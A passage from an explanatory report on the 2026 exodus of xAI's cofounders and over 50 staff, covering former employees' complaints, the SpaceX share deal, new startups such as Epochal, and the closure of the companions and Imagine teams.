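Musk wrote that xAI had turned down many talented people over the years, some without an interview, and apologised. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* that Musk and a colleague were going back through the rejected applications.

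### Former staff on catching up and on safety

The two former employees who spoke to Field in February gave a different account, saying xAI had become a frustrating place to work. One said many people at the company were disillusioned by its focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety. He also felt it was "stuck in the catch-up phase". The other said that copying what OpenAI had done a year earlier "is not how you beat OpenAI". The first also said that the leaders disagreed about which features should come first and that infighting sometimes held up the work.

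Vahid Kazemi made the complaint about originality under his own name, but he directed it at the whole industry, writing that "All AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring." A former colleague who was starting a company called Nuraline wrote that he had seen "raw intelligence" become "lobotomized by the finest human errors". That sounds closer to a criticism of xAI, though he did not name the errors.

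These accounts are about staff in general, and neither of Field's sources claimed to know why a particular cofounder had left. The Decoder headlined its article *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, but the text attributes the disillusion only to "many people at the company", as Field's source had.

Someone unhappy that xAI lags behind OpenAI may want it to move faster, while someone worried about safety may want more time for testing. Both would dislike seeing engineers work on sexual companions, which does nothing for safety and little for the main model. That may be why both complaints came up in the same interviews.

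### Money from the SpaceX deal

Most of the founders could afford to leave by February 2026. SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. At that price, someone who owned 0.1% of xAI would have received SpaceX shares worth $250 million. The founders' stakes are not public, but early employees at successful startups often own considerably more than 0.1%.

Staff could not easily turn the shares into cash, because SpaceX did not list on the stock market until 12 June and employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell. However, a large holding in a company about to go public makes it much easier to go without a salary or start a business. Field writes that the deal gave employees with shares more "runway" for their own ideas, meaning more time before they would need income.

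Later events support this for at least two founders. Babuschkin was reportedly ready to put up to $100 million of his own money into River AI, although he had left before the SpaceX deal. Guodong Zhang put $100 million into Epochal, which he launched with Dai and Kroiss on 24 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*, found no outside investors in Epochal.

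Epochal wants to teach AI to predict events. Its first product lets an AI agent browse the internet as it was on a chosen date, using an archive of more than a trillion pages that goes back over 30 years. A model could forecast an election using only what was online that morning, then learn from its error. Traders similarly test their strategies on old market data. The project is very different from what the three were doing at xAI, which fits the complaint that the large laboratories all build the same thing.

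Geo News suggested that the founders may have wanted to cash out before a downturn. This is less convincing, since shareholders do not have to resign to sell, and people who resign usually lose their unvested shares. The founders who left in February and March, months before the flotation, might have earned more by staying a little longer.

Money therefore explains when people left better than why. It let them act on reasons they already had, which differed from one founder to the next. Kazemi suggested one such reason, that the merger itself had made staff reconsider because a small AI company can grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company". Employees who had joined a startup hoping its shares would multiply now owned part of a company where that was much less likely.

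Staff could also leave for rival employers. The Next Web reports that Meta had offered top researchers as much as $300 million over four years. Most of the founders did not take such jobs, but many of the people below them did.

### Exits with a public link to safety

Babuschkin is the only one of the eleven who gave safety as a reason for leaving, and he praised xAI when he left. Ba's job involved safety, but the only reported cause of his exit is the argument over performance. Yang left because he was ill. Kosic returned to OpenAI more than a year before most of the events that brought xAI's safety work to public attention.

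It is less clear why Zhang left. By then he was in charge of image generation, the product at the centre of the January scandal, though Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) does not say when he took charge of it. Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him, left at about the same time. Kim says he sent Zhang his report on bias in August 2025. This puts Zhang close to two disputes about safety, but there is no public evidence that either led him to leave, and he might have left because Musk was unhappy with the product.

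Nordeen seems the least likely to have left over safety or working hours. He had worked on Tesla's self-driving programme before 2023, and Business Insider called him Musk's "right-hand operator". Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* said he resigned, but Geo News reported that xAI had abruptly cut off his access to its systems. If that is correct, he may not have left by choice.

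The departures affected safety whatever their causes. Staff could previously take concerns to a founder, as Kim did with Ba and Zhang, and some founders had known Musk for years and could argue with him directly. That did not always help, and Kim alleges that a founder fired him. But the managers who replaced the founders came mostly from SpaceX and Cursor and had less experience of Grok's earlier failures, so they may not know, for example, that a filter is there because removing it once caused problems.

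### More than 50 further exits by May

The cofounders were a small part of the departures. By 11 February, at least six other researchers had announced in recent weeks that they were leaving, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). A month later, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that about a dozen senior engineers had left. In May, The Information reported that, besides the cofounders, more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok's models had left since SpaceX bought the company in February.

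The figure of about 50 departures combines people who resigned with people the company laid off or fired, so it does not show how many were unhappy. At least 11 went to Meta and at least seven to Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, according to Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026). At least 18 of those who left, more than a third, therefore had skills that a competitor wanted immediately.

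xAI lost people from some of its most important teams, including the leaders of Grok's coding and voice work. Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) reports that the people who looked after the infrastructure for building new frontier models also left. Kroiss, who led pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, had already left in March. It is unclear how many people stayed on the pre-training team.

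The choice of pre-training data matters for safety because it affects how much a model knows about subjects such as pathogens or explosives. Later training can teach a model to refuse, but the knowledge usually remains. When the people who chose the data leave, their successors have to work out from records what went into the model and why.

It is hard to say what share of the staff 50 people represent. The best available base is the roughly 300 employees who were not tutors in March 2025. On that base, one in six had left in under four months, a pace that would remove half the staff in a year. But the figure is a year old and includes people who worked mainly on X. If hiring had doubled it to 600 by early 2026, the loss would be one in twelve, or a quarter over a full year. Even the lower rate would be heavy for a team that relies on its members' knowledge of how they built the last model.

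Nolan noted that researchers often move between AI laboratories or start companies, but she called the scale of the exits at xAI unusual, even though only two cofounders and six other researchers had just left when she wrote. The exits were mild by the standards of Musk's companies. Twitter lost roughly 80% of its workforce within months of his takeover, according to The Next Web. Wayt wrote in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that Tesla lost major executives in the same week that Wu and Ba left xAI.

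The loss of all eleven cofounders in so short a time is more unusual than the other departures. A laboratory can lose 50 engineers in a few months because a competitor pays more, but it is much rarer for eight founders to leave in the same ten weeks that their company becomes part of a group worth over a trillion dollars.

xAI was hiring too. Particle News, which publishes automated summaries, reported nearly a dozen recruits in the weeks before the end of March, against dozens of departures. In August SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion, a figure Infobae takes from Investing.com, and so gained a whole company of engineers. In the same month Musk still had hundreds of engineers in the group chat he renamed. The AI business did not run out of people, but by then many of them had played no part in building Grok.

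### Teams closed in 2026

The later losses came mostly from management decisions. The company first paused Macrohard, around the time Pohlen left and only weeks after he had taken charge of it. Later in the year, Tesla engineers working on a project named Digital Optimus moved to improving Grok's core abilities, IBTimes UK reports.

The companions project ended in September 2026, 14 months after Ani launched. In February, Nolan had cited a Financial Times report that Musk was frustrated because the companions had not held users' attention as well as he had hoped.

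Ending the project probably reduced one risk, since the company would stop developing characters written to hold people's attention. IBTimes UK does not report whether existing users lost access to the characters.

The largest closure was that of the Imagine team in November. The New York Times reported that some of the team's roughly 60 members had lost their jobs, while The Information reported that SpaceX had cut about 60 posts and kept a small group to maintain the product. Both reports could be true if many of the 60 moved to other teams. SpaceX had not confirmed the cuts when Infobae wrote about them.

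In March, Musk promised that the next version of Imagine would be "epic" and said the company was doubling down on it. By November its thinking had changed for three reasons, according to the summaries that Infobae drew on: video needs far more computing power than text, independent tests put Imagine behind the best rival models, and SpaceX had given higher priority to coding tools and Grok Bot. The share-sale filing also showed that xAI and X had made an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, Free Malaysia Today reported, and SpaceX could rent the AI business's chips to other companies.

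OpenAI made a similar choice in 2026, when it discontinued its video tool, Sora, because of computing costs and shifted resources to business software and coding. The closure of the Imagine team is therefore weak evidence of disorder at xAI, although Musk's change of mind within eight months will not have encouraged engineers to stay.

OpenAI discontinued its product, while SpaceX kept Imagine available and removed most of the people who worked on it. A small maintenance group may be enough to keep the service running, but it would have much more trouble designing and testing new restrictions within days if another wave of requests like January's came. However, a team that adds few features gives users fewer new things to misuse, and the restrictions xAI introduced after the scandal may hold without much work if someone in the remaining group has the job of checking them.
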